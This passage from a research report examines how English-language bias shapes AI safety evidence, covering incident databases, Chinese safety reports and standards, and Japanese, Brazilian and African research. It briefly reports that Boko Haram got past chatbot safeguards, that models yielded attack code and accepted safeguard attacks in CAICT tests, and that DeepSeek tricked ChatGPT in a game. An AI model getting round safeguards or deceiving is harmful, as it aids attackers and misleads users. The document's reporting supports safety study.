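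The AI Incident Database (AIID) website has since gained a Japanese version, though on at least one incident page the buttons are in Japanese and the database's notes on the case are still in English. The policy seems to have had little effect on what people submit. Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, two and a half years after the announcement, and wrote that its reports came "almost exclusively" from English-language media. They give no percentage, but AIID tags each report with its source language and lets anyone download the data, so the exact share should be quick to calculate.

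The 2022 plan covered what happens after someone submits a foreign-language article, but a contributor still has to find the article first. Better translation software may have made finding such articles easier since March 2025.

### Why so few incidents come from Africa

Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, calculated that African countries averaged about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and 4.2% of those in AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. Applying those shares to the totals above gives roughly 190 entries in AIM and 60 in AIID, for a continent of more than 1.5 billion people. Population is a crude measure, since fewer people use AI in much of Africa than in Europe or the United States, but the gap between Africa's population and its share of recorded incidents is large enough to need explaining.

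Iradukunda, a researcher at the ILINA Program who studies AI governance in the Global South, argues that the gap exists because few people in Africa monitor AI harms, not because of the databases, which can collect only what someone has made public. She points out that AIID already scans African news sites and fact-checking services. Her article appeared on AIID's own blog, but the argument is plausible. It is also consistent with AIID having a larger African share than AIM, even though AIID has few contributors and AIM processes far more news.

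Her explanation and a language effect could produce the same numbers:

entries = harms × share made public × share of public cases that the database picks up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI systems caused 1,000 harms in Africa over the period. If journalists or others made 10% of them public and AIID recorded 60% of those, it would have 60 entries, and the remedy would be more investigators in Africa. AIID would also have 60 entries if they made 60% public and it recorded 10% of those, but the remedy would then be more multilingual contributors to AIID.

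To separate the two, researchers could search African news archives in English, French, Portuguese, Arabic and Swahili, list the AI incidents they find, and look up each one in both databases. Language would be a likely cause if AIID had half the incidents from English-language newspapers in Kenya and Nigeria but a tenth of those from French-language newspapers in Senegal and Ivory Coast, but not if the rates were similar. To estimate how many harms never become public, researchers would need sources other than the press, such as victim surveys, police fraud reports and complaints to data-protection authorities.

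Without such data, even the types of incident in the databases are hard to interpret. Most of the African incidents involve deepfakes (fake video or audio of real people), scams and fraud. Iradukunda suggests that these harms are easier to discover than ones inside institutions. They may also be prominent because AIID relies partly on fact-checkers, who spend much of their time on fake videos and are unlikely to notice, for example, that a bank's software is rejecting too many loans.

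Iradukunda also explains why a few missing incidents could matter outside Africa. A July 2026 report described how the terrorist group Boko Haram had got around the safeguards of widely available models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. Groups elsewhere can use the same models. A database could lose more useful information by missing that one case than by missing a hundred deepfake scams that resemble one another.

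### An Indonesian collection

EngageMedia's work in Indonesia partly tests the language effect, because it starts from incidents that are already public. Its *Media Monitoring Repository of AI Incidents in Indonesia* covers cases from 2022 onwards and is partly inspired by AIAAIC. According to EngageMedia's *2022-2024 Media Monitoring*, the team searches national news outlets such as Tempo and Kompas, as well as X, Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and Instagram, and accepts reports from third parties. Searching social media matters because a driver or a student may complain online about a system no newspaper has covered.

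Desyana and Nasution count 104 cases, of which 74 are from 2025:

| Type of problem | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or reliability | 4 | 24 |
| Business or employment | 2 | 15 |
| Authenticity or integrity | 4 | 10 |
| Behaviour or negligence leading to crime | 5 | 10 |
| Accessibility | 2 | 5 |
| Accountability and transparency | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 74 |

Desyana and Nasution interpret the rise as a sign that harm is growing quickly. They may be right, but a team that gets better at searching will also find more cases, and the table does not show how much of the rise comes from each.

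Deepfakes are the most common kind of incident in Indonesia too, according to EngageMedia's *2025 is Indonesia’s Year of AI-ing Dangerously*. But 33 of its 74 cases from 2025 did not involve generative AI, the technology behind deepfakes and chatbots. Six concern the police force's electronic traffic tickets. In an earlier ticket case, a man was fined because someone else had copied his number plate onto a car of a different colour and model. Drivers for ride-hailing apps describe working over 12 hours a day to reach the level at which the app gives them enough customers. Residents of Batam, an island with 18 new data centres, report more frequent water shortages.

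Some of these incidents would be new to a reader of the international databases, but the type of failure would be familiar. AIID already has a case in which a camera mistook the writing on a woman's shirt for a number plate and a driver got the fine. With the Indonesian ticket, the camera apparently read the plate correctly, but the system wrongly treated the plate as belonging to the car. Engineers could fix the first problem and still have the second.

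The collection also records what happened after the incidents. Police arrested suspects in three cases, a court ruled in one, and the government suspended one service, WorldApp, over its collection of biometric data. Researchers who use incident databases to study accountability would want records of these outcomes, which local news outlets are more likely than foreign ones to report.

### One scam in three collections

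At least one of EngageMedia's cases is in both international databases. In that case, scammers used deepfake videos of President Prabowo Subianto and other officials to offer government aid that didn't exist, then charged people a fee to receive it. Police announced an arrest in January 2025.

AIM has at least three entries on this scam or the network behind it. The first, dated 22 January, uses the Indonesian articles. The second, the OECD's *Indonesian President Deepfake Scam Defrauds Citizens* (2025), is dated 2 March and says the videos had spread across 20 provinces. The third, the OECD's *Legal Action Taken Over Deepfake Fraud Impersonating President and Officials* (2025), is from late April. Anyone who counted AIM's entries without checking for duplicates would probably count one scam three times.

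AIID has a single incident with four reports. Its editors mention the earlier arrests in the notes but write that "most reporting on this incident" began on 2 March. AIM's first entry contains dozens of Indonesian articles from more than five weeks earlier. The editors may have meant only the later wave of videos. If not, the note is a small example of a language effect, because AIID recorded the incident but dated the coverage from when it reached sources its contributors follow.

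The local collection isn't always more accurate. Desyana and Nasution write that the scam cost its victims billions of rupiah, but several of the Indonesian articles in AIM report that 11 people lost about 30 million rupiah (under $2,000) in total. The larger figure may include later waves or other members of the network. The difference matters because on EngageMedia's severity scale for economic harm, a loss of 30 million rupiah is minor to moderate and a loss of over 500 million is a disaster.

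A single match is weak evidence of overall coverage, especially for a scam that impersonated a president. The AI Incident Database (AIID) does have at least one less prominent Indonesian case. Its *general public of indonesia* page lists a fake video of the preacher Ujang Bustomi that offered people money on Facebook. This case rests on one report, so someone must have been following fairly local news, but it is another deepfake scam.

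Nobody seems to have checked whether the rest of EngageMedia's cases are in AIID and AIM. Doing so would give a direct estimate of the share of public Indonesian incidents that each database includes. With only 104 cases in the collection, it would make more sense to check them all than to rely on a small sample. If 5 of 20 randomly chosen cases were in AIID, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

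The researcher would also need rules for what counts as a match. EngageMedia describes a deepfake in which the celebrity Raffi Ahmad appears to promote a gambling site. AIM also has an entry on a Raffi Ahmad deepfake, the OECD's *Deepfake AI Scam Impersonates Raffi Ahmad for Fraudulent Prize Scheme* (2025), but that deepfake offered a fake prize of 100 million rupiah. The two appear to be different scams, even though they share a victim and a method.

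Some cases would be absent from AIID for reasons unrelated to language. EngageMedia covers "other emerging technology" as well as AI, and its cases include phone-tracking software and the payment rules of Google's app store. An AIID editor could reasonably reject both even if the reports were in English. Other cases have already had international coverage. Tempo worked with journalists in 11 countries on the phone-tracking story, and Rest of World, an English-language news site, has reported on Indonesia's data centres. The best test of a language effect would be cases that clearly involve AI and have been covered only by Indonesian sources, such as some of the traffic tickets and drivers' complaints.

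### Differences in what the news covers

Even if databases picked up the same share of news in every country, they would still reflect differences in what journalists cover. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles about AI from outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to identify the negative effects mentioned in each article and sort them by the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall, but Israeli and Indian outlets covered them in a substantially smaller share of articles than outlets in the other four countries did.

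A companion study by the same researchers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered more countries, examining 42,853 articles from 27 countries in Asia, Africa, Europe, the Middle East, North America and Oceania. Of six risk categories, articles covered risks to society most often, followed by risks to legal rights, and covered environmental risks least. The emphasis again varied by country, and also by the outlet's political leaning.

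Both studies used only articles in English. Allaham and his colleagues say they preferred English for the six-country study so that they could check the articles themselves. Coverage therefore differs between countries even when the language is the same. The mix of risks in a database of English-language news would depend on how much of the news came from India and how much from the United States.

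The studies can't show whether news in other languages differs further. Israel's English-language outlets write partly for readers abroad, and its Hebrew press may have other priorities, as may Indian newspapers in Hindi or Tamil. In the 27-country study, the restriction to English was one of several steps that shrank the sample. The researchers began with 1.2 million articles from 21,383 outlets. They kept only outlets on a list of national English-language sources, removed those without a suitable rating for political bias, and then lost most of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links. The final sample came from 168 outlets, fewer than 1% of the original number.

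The studies also do not measure how much harm occurs. Indian outlets might write less about job losses because AI has eliminated fewer jobs in India, because their editors find the subject less interesting, or because they prefer to cover the growth of India's technology industry. Determining which of these is true would require employment data as well as newspapers.

### What later studies inherit

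The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's contents into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising or falling. As the title makes clear, the results describe media reports, but a policymaker could easily take a theme's falling share as evidence that the problem is becoming less common.

A change in AIM's sources could also create a false trend. Suppose AIM began to take in more Indonesian news, and a third of it concerned deepfakes, compared with a fifth of the English news. The share of deepfakes in AIM would then rise even if deepfakes had not become more common. The OECD is applying its new classification method to entries from before November 2024, which should make the labels more consistent, but this would not by itself add non-English articles that the earlier system never collected.

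Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are safer than raw totals because a stable bias cancels out. The reasoning is easy to check. If a database records a share *s* of all harms, then

(later count ÷ earlier count) = (later harms ÷ earlier harms) × (later *s* ÷ earlier *s*).

When *s* stays the same, the last term is 1 and the counts rise exactly as fast as the harms. But if AIID's contributors start using translation tools and the share of Indonesian harms they record rises from 2% to 4%, the count for Indonesia doubles even if the harms don't change. Improving a database's coverage of other languages therefore makes its past and present figures harder to compare. A database could reduce the problem by publishing counts by source language, so users could follow English reports alone over the whole period.

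Richards and colleagues handle the bias differently in their analysis of 962 AIID incidents, which examines how companies, governments and the public respond to AI failures. They warn that their percentages describe the database, not AI harm in general, and they mainly compare similar incidents, such as those that did and did not lead to an official response. This avoids false claims about how common each harm is, but it can't capture types of response that appear only in places or languages that AIID covers poorly.

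The databases can also influence research that doesn't use their incidents as data. To find articles about AI for the six-country news study, Allaham and colleagues took 31 keywords from the New York Times and another nine from 2,724 articles in AIID. If those articles were as overwhelmingly English as Richards and colleagues describe, all 40 keywords reflect how English-speaking journalists write about AI. A list drawn from EngageMedia's sources might have included the Indonesian for "electronic ticket", which could find harmful systems that local journalists never describe as AI.

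## Chinese-language research and policy documents on AI safety

Chinese work on AI safety reaches English-language syntheses by two main routes. Researchers at universities and companies write technical papers in English and post them on arXiv, where foreign reviewers can easily find them. Standards bodies, state think tanks and many legal scholars write mostly in Chinese, so foreign readers depend on a few people to translate or summarise their work. A synthesis could therefore cite dozens of Chinese papers and still miss most of what Chinese institutions have written about AI safety.

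### Technical papers

Most figures on this research come from Concordia AI. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before. "Frontier" here covers the most capable general models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering.

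The July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026 and about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Monthly counts vary more than six-month averages, but output has probably grown three- or fourfold in two years. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about a tenth of the papers.

For the 2024 report, Concordia collected preprints and papers to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It left out research on smaller models, acknowledging that this excluded many papers relevant to safety. It also left out most work on protecting AI systems from attack, although the term *anquan* covers that too. The number of Chinese papers on AI safety, broadly defined, must therefore be higher than Concordia's count.

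These criteria don't mention language, but the papers that Concordia highlights appear to be in English. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of its newsletter AI Safety in China, lists 12 recent technical papers from institutions such as Zhejiang University and the National University of Defense Technology, all with English titles. Concordia chose them as examples, so they are not a random sample.

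The counts are good evidence that Chinese researchers publish a lot of safety research in English. These researchers may also publish a lot in Chinese, which the counts would mostly miss because the team looked mainly on arXiv and at international conferences. To check, someone could sample authors from Concordia's database, which has over 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, and look up what they have published in Chinese journals.

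Some of the English papers are about Chinese-language systems, so an English-only rule doesn't exclude them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework that the repository took from a 2023 arXiv paper. The framework sorts risks into eight safety scenarios and six kinds of instruction attack. Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published a test, FLAMES, that covers Chinese values such as harmony alongside standard principles of harmlessness.

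### CAICT's safety report

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It helps set AI standards and runs safety tests. In November 2025 it released a 58-page report on AI safety, which Concordia summarised in issue 24 of AI Safety in China.

CAICT ranks risks for government attention by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence gets medium-low priority, because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.

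The report also gives results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low, and one "controllable". When testers without expertise described the program they wanted, they got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Models refused fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards.

CAICT's report probably has no official English version. In the same issue, Concordia links to English and Chinese versions of a government white paper on arms control and of a conference report, but doesn't do this for CAICT's report. CAICT does publish in English when it wants foreign readers. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, it led the launch of voluntary safety commitments for companies, and Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, printed the full text in Chinese and English.

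An English translation of the November report does exist, thanks to Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter. He links to it from ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, where he also says that he had got through only half of the document. Concordia's summary and Ding's list of takeaways have little in common:

| Content of CAICT's report | Concordia's summary | Ding's takeaways |
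|---|---|---|
| Risk ratings for 15 coding models | Yes | Yes |
| How often non-experts obtained attack code | Yes | No |
| Medium-low priority for loss of control | Yes | No |
| How Chinese and foreign safety tests differ | Yes | No |
| Sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model | No | Yes |
| A 200% rise in one model's harmful output under attack | No | Yes |
| A prompt that made R1 reason without stopping | No | Yes |

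Both writers chose reasonably for their readers, but anyone who read only one of them would miss about half of this list, which is a problem for a synthesis that uses a summary in place of the report.

None of the three big English syntheses seems to have used CAICT's report. The MIT repository includes only English documents, and the UN panel cites nothing in Chinese. The International AI Safety Report came out about ten weeks after CAICT's, which left little time to include it. CAICT's report is not among its first 173 references, though it may appear later in the list.

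Including the report would probably strengthen existing concerns about AI-assisted hacking more than it would change any conclusion. It would be of limited use to someone choosing a model because, according to Ding, most of the results are anonymous.

CAICT's reports are also easy to confuse. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance", 2026) has "2025" on the cover but came out in January 2026. ChinAI translated the first half of a slide version as *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* and asked readers for help with the full text. An English reference to "CAICT 2025" could mean either report.

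Of the first 27 footnotes in the January report, 24 cite English-language pages or papers, including work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. The share would be lower if CAICT also footnoted the many Chinese regulations it discusses. *国际人工智能安全报告* (Bengio, 2025) summarises the first International AI Safety Report, the main English synthesis, in Chinese. CAICT clearly follows the English literature much more closely than English syntheses follow CAICT's work.

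### TC260's documents on AI agents

In spring 2026, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published a 90-page report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Concordia's summary, it identifies 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action. Most are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control. TC260 also proposes eight new standards and prioritises six of them for the next one to two years.

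The agent report could help a foreign analyst predict what Chinese companies will soon have to do, but Concordia covers its 90 pages in a few paragraphs and mentions no English version. A translator may also need permission. *网络安全标准化技术研究报告* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI-driven industrial robots that TC260 issued in March, includes a notice that forbids translating any part without the committee's written consent but allows people to quote findings if they name the source. If the agent report has the same notice, summaries would be allowed but an unofficial translation would not. CAICT asks only that people who reuse text from its January report credit it.

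TC260 issued a second document on agents on 1 July, a set of guidelines for organisations that deploy or use them. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) records the date and intended audience. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* adds a sentence on the guidelines' purpose and links to a page for members. An English-speaking reviewer could learn from these notices that the guidelines exist, but not much about what they require. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) is an English news item that similarly reports the existence of a white paper from China Telecom, Huawei and others but gives little of its content.

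English-language sources translate the committee's name differently, which makes it harder to search for. Digital Policy Alert calls it the National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee, while SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), from a European standards office, calls it the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. SESEC translates the name of the committee's ninth working group as "AI Security", and Concordia translates it as "AI Safety". A search for "AI safety" could therefore find Concordia's account of the group and miss SESEC's.

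The agent report came out too late for the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel, which published in July, could have cited it but didn't.

Translations can take far longer than the three months the UN panel had for its report. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows that CSET translated TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements* five weeks after publication, but a July 2024 plan for China's AI standards as a whole took fifteen months.

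### A few intermediaries

Much of this material reaches English readers through Concordia, Ding and CSET. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, has translated Chinese laws and regulations on technology. A newer newsletter, the China AI Bulletin, also follows Chinese primary sources, and says that discussions of international coordination often involve people with an incomplete or outdated picture of China. The newsletter has an interest in making this claim, but the lack of Chinese references in the UN panel's report is consistent with it.

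The intermediaries select documents for different reasons. Concordia focuses on frontier risks, so its summary of CAICT's report notes that the report doesn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Concordia's 2024 report excludes military AI and most of AI security. Ding lets his readers vote on what he translates. They chose CAICT's January report by a wide margin over "The People who Resist AI", an article Ding had preferred. A document that neither newsletter covers could easily remain unknown to anyone who doesn't read Chinese.

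Errors can last because so few people check the originals. In 2025, Ding reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks and concluded that CAICT's had narrowed to focus largely on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). He repeated this view when he translated the January report. He then read the November report, found the detailed coding tests, and wrote that he had been wrong. An English synthesis that relied on the earlier issues would have repeated the mistake, and its reviewers would have needed to read Chinese to catch it.

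The sources also overlap. EconoTimes took its paper counts from Concordia, and The Economist has cited Concordia's database, so if two English publications agree on how much safety research China produces, they may both be quoting Concordia. Ding recommended the first edition of Concordia's report to his readers. Someone from Concordia also helped write the International AI Safety Report, and the organisation belongs to TC260's AI safety working group. That membership probably helps Concordia understand the committee, but could also make it slower to criticise the committee.

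Readers can also end up with old versions of documents. The MIT repository's list from December 2025 includes the 2024 version of TC260's safety governance framework. By September 2026, the framework had reached version 3.0, according to the archive of AI Safety in China.

Still, a synthesis team that read these newsletters and asked their writers what it had missed would learn a lot for little effort. The newsletters also cover material that formal searches would miss. In March 2026 China's Ministry of State Security issued a guide to the risks of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, under the title "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and no sensible search string for AI safety would include "lobster". AI Safety in China reports that the title got more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

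### Law and ethics

Legal and political scholarship is harder to find than technical papers, because much of it appears only in Chinese journals. Issue 24 of Concordia's newsletter summarises two such essays. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, argues that AI models with their safeguards removed could make biological terrorism easier, and that no binding international treaty deals with this. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that the central government should have legal power to suspend AI development in extreme cases, because a future superintelligent system could threaten human survival.

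Zhou's essay would be enough to refute a claim that Chinese legal scholars ignore existential risk, but it can't show that many of them agree with Zhou. Zhou acknowledges that they have no consensus even on whether China needs a comprehensive AI law. Three groups of scholars have now drafted versions of such a law, including a 13-page draft from Nanjing University, but two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed having one.

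Junhua Zhu's 2022 review of AI ethics in Chinese academia found that Chinese scholars' worries about short-term effects largely matched those in international guidelines, while their views on long-term effects differed more. They also tended to prefer binding regulation to voluntary guidelines. Many English-language researchers have compared countries by reviewing published ethics guidelines, but this method could easily miss that preference because it includes only documents by people who thought guidelines were worth writing.

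Foreign researchers who read Chinese can still have trouble getting the texts. In 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic publications, suspended many foreign libraries' access to theses and conference proceedings, though journal articles remained available. Readers at those libraries would still be able to get journal essays like Xiao's and Zhou's through CNKI, but not a Chinese equivalent of the invented Recife thesis. A reviewer abroad who finds no Chinese theses on a subject should check whether their library can still search for them before concluding that none exist.

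### Tests that nobody can read

Translating Chinese-language sources can't recover safety evidence that companies haven't published. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 models had a published safety result that could be matched to a specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

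The companies may have run tests privately. Chinese institutions certainly run them, and AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* says Concordia's database already contained over 40 Chinese safety evaluations. CAICT's ratings are anonymous, so a reader can learn that two of the 15 coding models are high risk but not which two. Such ratings probably wouldn't meet SemiAnalysis's standard either.

Most Chinese models have no published Chinese-language safety results to translate, so language is probably not the main reason an English synthesis has few results for them.

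### Is the best work in English anyway?

For technical research, it is fairly convincing to argue that Chinese researchers publish their best work in English, so reviewers lose little by ignoring the rest. Researchers who want recognition abroad have good reason to write in English, and even CAICT cites some Chinese research in that language. Its January report cites English arXiv papers from Tsinghua University, on contaminated Chinese text in the vocabulary of OpenAI's models, and from the Harbin Institute of Technology, on image processing. Some good technical work may appear only in Chinese, but including it probably wouldn't change a review of attack methods or interpretability much.

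Concordia now runs its own tests of frontier models and reports the results in English, which reduces the need for CAICT's results. But CAICT is government-backed and may have different access to companies and choose different tests, so a second, independent set of results is still useful. CAICT notes that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

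That difference also makes Chinese results risky to combine with foreign ones. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that standards released by China's internet regulator in March 2025 extend the Communist Party's control of information in the name of AI safety. A model could score well on a test based on such standards by refusing to discuss politics, and averaging that score with one for refusing to help build weapons would be meaningless. Reviewers therefore need to check what a test measures before they include its scores.

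Some of the Chinese material is also weak. Ding found that CAICT's January slides cite a board game in which DeepSeek tricked ChatGPT into accepting invented rules. CAICT calls the game Chinese chess, but Ding thinks it was ordinary chess, from a match covered on YouTube. Reviewers would be right to give such an anecdote little weight, just as they would if it were in English.

The argument fails for standards, regulations and statements of government priorities. A standard matters to a policymaker because companies may have to follow it, whatever its quality, and no one can learn what TC260 plans to require from an English paper on AI agents, however good the paper is.

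Ignoring these documents could also give a false impression of Chinese priorities. A reader of only the technical papers would see rapid growth in research on frontier risks and might conclude that Chinese institutions were equally concerned. But CAICT gave loss of control only medium-low priority in its November report. That ranking may already be out of date, because Concordia reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had begun to warn about loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

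## Regional conferences and university repositories in Japan, Brazil and Africa

The most direct way to find safety research that syntheses miss is to look in collections that reviewers rarely search. The proceedings of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, the Brazilian Computer Society (SBC) and the AfricaNLP workshop are three such collections, all free online. This section discusses about a dozen papers and theses, mostly from these proceedings and Brazilian university repositories. They are too few to show how much a typical synthesis misses. More than half are about social bias, and several are in English.

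### A Japanese dataset with three English papers

AnswerCarefully is a set of questions that a Japanese chatbot should handle with care, each with a model answer. The first version came out in April 2024 and the second that September, according to *AnswerCarefully Dataset* (NII-LLMC, 2024), a page from the language-model centre at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. 鈴木, 勝又 and colleagues (2025) described it in *AnswerCarefully*, a Japanese paper for the association's annual meeting in March 2025. Three months later, the same team posted an English paper with the same name (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025).

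Annotators wrote the 1,800 questions by hand, using risk categories from the English dataset Do-Not-Answer. About a third are specific to Japan, such as those on "special fraud", in which callers pose as relatives or officials to get money.

To test the AnswerCarefully dataset, the team gave a Japanese model extra training on general helpfulness data, with and without the dataset's questions. GPT-4 then graded the model's answers to 336 questions held back from training. The best version repeated the safety data 16 times. It reduced harmful answers from 44.5% to 15.3% and raised answers that were both safe and useful from 43.6% to 71.9%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse. When GPT-4 was given reference answers, its grades agreed with human grades about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. Human graders also scored 12 models on 183 questions and found large differences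 in safety, even though none of the questions used tricks to get around safeguards.

Most of this is available in English. The abstract by Suzuki and colleagues reports the training result and the test of 12 models, and their update adds English translations of the questions. *LLM-jp* (2024), an English paper on the project that built the model, described the first version of the dataset in July 2024, before the Japanese conference. A third English paper, *AnswerCarefully* (2026), appeared at LREC, an international conference on language resources.

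Some of the supporting work is harder to get. For the detailed grading rules, 鈴木 and colleagues refer readers to another paper in the same Japanese proceedings. They cite six papers in all from the association's 2024 and 2025 meetings, on subjects such as social bias and misinformation, though some of these may have English versions. *AnswerCarefullyデータセットの拡張*, presented by 鈴木, 高橋 and Noe at the 2026 meeting, adds questions whose proper answer differs between regions and questions that combine text with an image. The abstract of the LREC paper still describes the 1,800-question version.

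There is probably more Japanese safety work than these papers show. In slides for an AI safety symposium, Sekine (2025) says that 316 people had joined the online chat of the centre's safety working group, though many of them may never publish anything. The slides also list separate datasets on toxic text, misinformation and attacks on models.

The association keeps its proceedings on its own website. The Japanese AnswerCarefully paper has page numbers and an open licence but shows no DOI, so OpenAlex may not list it. It is unclear whether Scopus or Web of Science lists the paper. An English-speaking reviewer could still find the preprint.

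AnswerCarefully would add little to a catalogue of risk types, because the team took its 61 categories from Do-Not-Answer and later trimmed them to 56. The new material is in its questions, which would be more useful to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot would help a Japanese fraudster.

### Brazilian conference papers

SBC's library, SOL, holds work in Portuguese and English. Of the ten journals SBC lists there, five publish only in English and five accept either language. But conference papers make up most of the collection. Viterbo and colleagues report that 18.5% of SOL's traffic came from outside Brazil in the year to June 2023.

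Some of SBC's rules affect who finds these papers. The publication manual, SBC (2024), bars events that already publish in SOL from moving to another library, such as those of ACM, IEEE or Springer. The papers therefore stay free to read but don't appear in the libraries that foreign reviewers usually search. Main-track papers must have DOIs, which help OpenAlex find them, but the companion volumes, which contain posters and entries to thesis competitions, are exempt. SBC's *Serviços de Publicação de Anais* (2025), a price list, lists a one-off fee of 287 reais (about $50) for indexing in reference databases, and half that for SBC's own events. At that price, the fee is unlikely to keep a conference out of Scopus.

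SBC lets authors submit the same work in two languages if the editors of both venues know and agree. But Viterbo and colleagues warn that simply republishing an article elsewhere can count as self-plagiarism, which could discourage authors from publishing an English version later.

*Me deixe pensar sobre isso!* ("Let me think about it!"), by Sena, Souza and colleagues, is one of the Portuguese papers in SOL. They adapted questions from StereoSet, an American test in which a model chooses between a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one. They began with 506 questions and kept 371 after two annotators checked them. They then compared OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, using direct questions and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

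| Share of stereotyped choices | GPT-4o mini, direct | GPT-4o mini, step by step | Sabiá-3, direct | Sabiá-3, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 51.0% | 49.0% | 42.6% | 40.3% |
| Race and ethnicity | 27.8% | 31.9% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Age | 91.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

Sabiá-3 chose fewer stereotypes overall, perhaps because it specialises in Brazilian Portuguese or because its filters are stricter. The age figures appear to be based on only 12 questions, so the two models differ by a single answer on direct questions. Sena and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting was best at suppressing racial bias, but in their results both models chose racial stereotypes more often with it. Reviewers would need to read the Portuguese results to find this contradiction, because it isn't apparent from the English abstract.

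SOL also contains *Clustering Discourses*, which has an English title. It combines machine learning with manual analysis to examine racial bias in short stories that language models wrote about women. Alves and colleagues' test of a chatbot filter is closer to what most safety reviewers look for, and it is in Portuguese.

Brazilian researchers also publish in Portuguese at PROPOR, an international conference on the computational processing of Portuguese. The ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, carries its proceedings, including the study by Melo and Souza. *Viés e Justiça em Modelos de Linguagem*, in the same proceedings, is a systematic review of 60 studies of bias in language models. Firmino, Nogueira and Reis (2026) found that most evaluations were in English and that researchers paid disproportionate attention to gender and treated it as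 binary. An English-only rule would exclude this review, though its finding about English agrees with what Yong and colleagues found in English-language sources.

This evidence does not suggest a large Portuguese literature. Sena and colleagues say that, as far as they know, few studies have looked at bias in Portuguese-language models, and they name five. Because they read Portuguese and know the local conferences, their list is better evidence of scarcity than a failed search by researchers without that knowledge would be.

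### AfricaNLP

AfricaNLP publishes research on African languages such as Hausa, Yoruba and Bambara, but it does not always meet in Africa. It met in Vienna in 2024 and 2025 and in Rabat in 2026, each time alongside a large international conference. Nearly all the titles in its proceedings are in English.

Reviewers can find papers from the *Workshop on African Natural Language Processing (AfricaNLP)* in different places depending on the year. AfricaNLP (2024) directs readers to OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review. AfricaNLP (2025) is the workshop's first formal proceedings, with 28 papers, and AfricaNLP (2026) has 30. The ACL Anthology's page for the workshop lists only those two years. Yong and colleagues' survey covered safety papers at ACL events only through 2024, so it probably missed the workshop. It is unclear whether Scopus or Web of Science lists the proceedings.

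Few of the 58 papers seem to be about safety. Judging by their titles, about seven deal with fraud, hate speech, bias, machine-written text or robustness. They include:

- MOZ-Smishing, a dataset for detecting fraudulent text messages about mobile money
- a study of how to tell machine-written Hausa from human writing
- a study of which languages people use for hate speech on Nigerian social media

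No title mentions harmful chatbot answers, refusals or jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). Two titles contain the word "alignment", but one is about a model that handles images and text in several languages, and the other is about matching sentences with their translations. A keyword search for alignment research could easily return both and miss the paper on fraud.

Judging papers by their titles can miss safety work, since a paper on medical translation could include a safety test. Other African meetings, such as the Deep Learning Indaba, may have more safety work than AfricaNLP. But if AfricaNLP is typical, a review team that searched African workshops for tests of chatbot safeguards would find very little.

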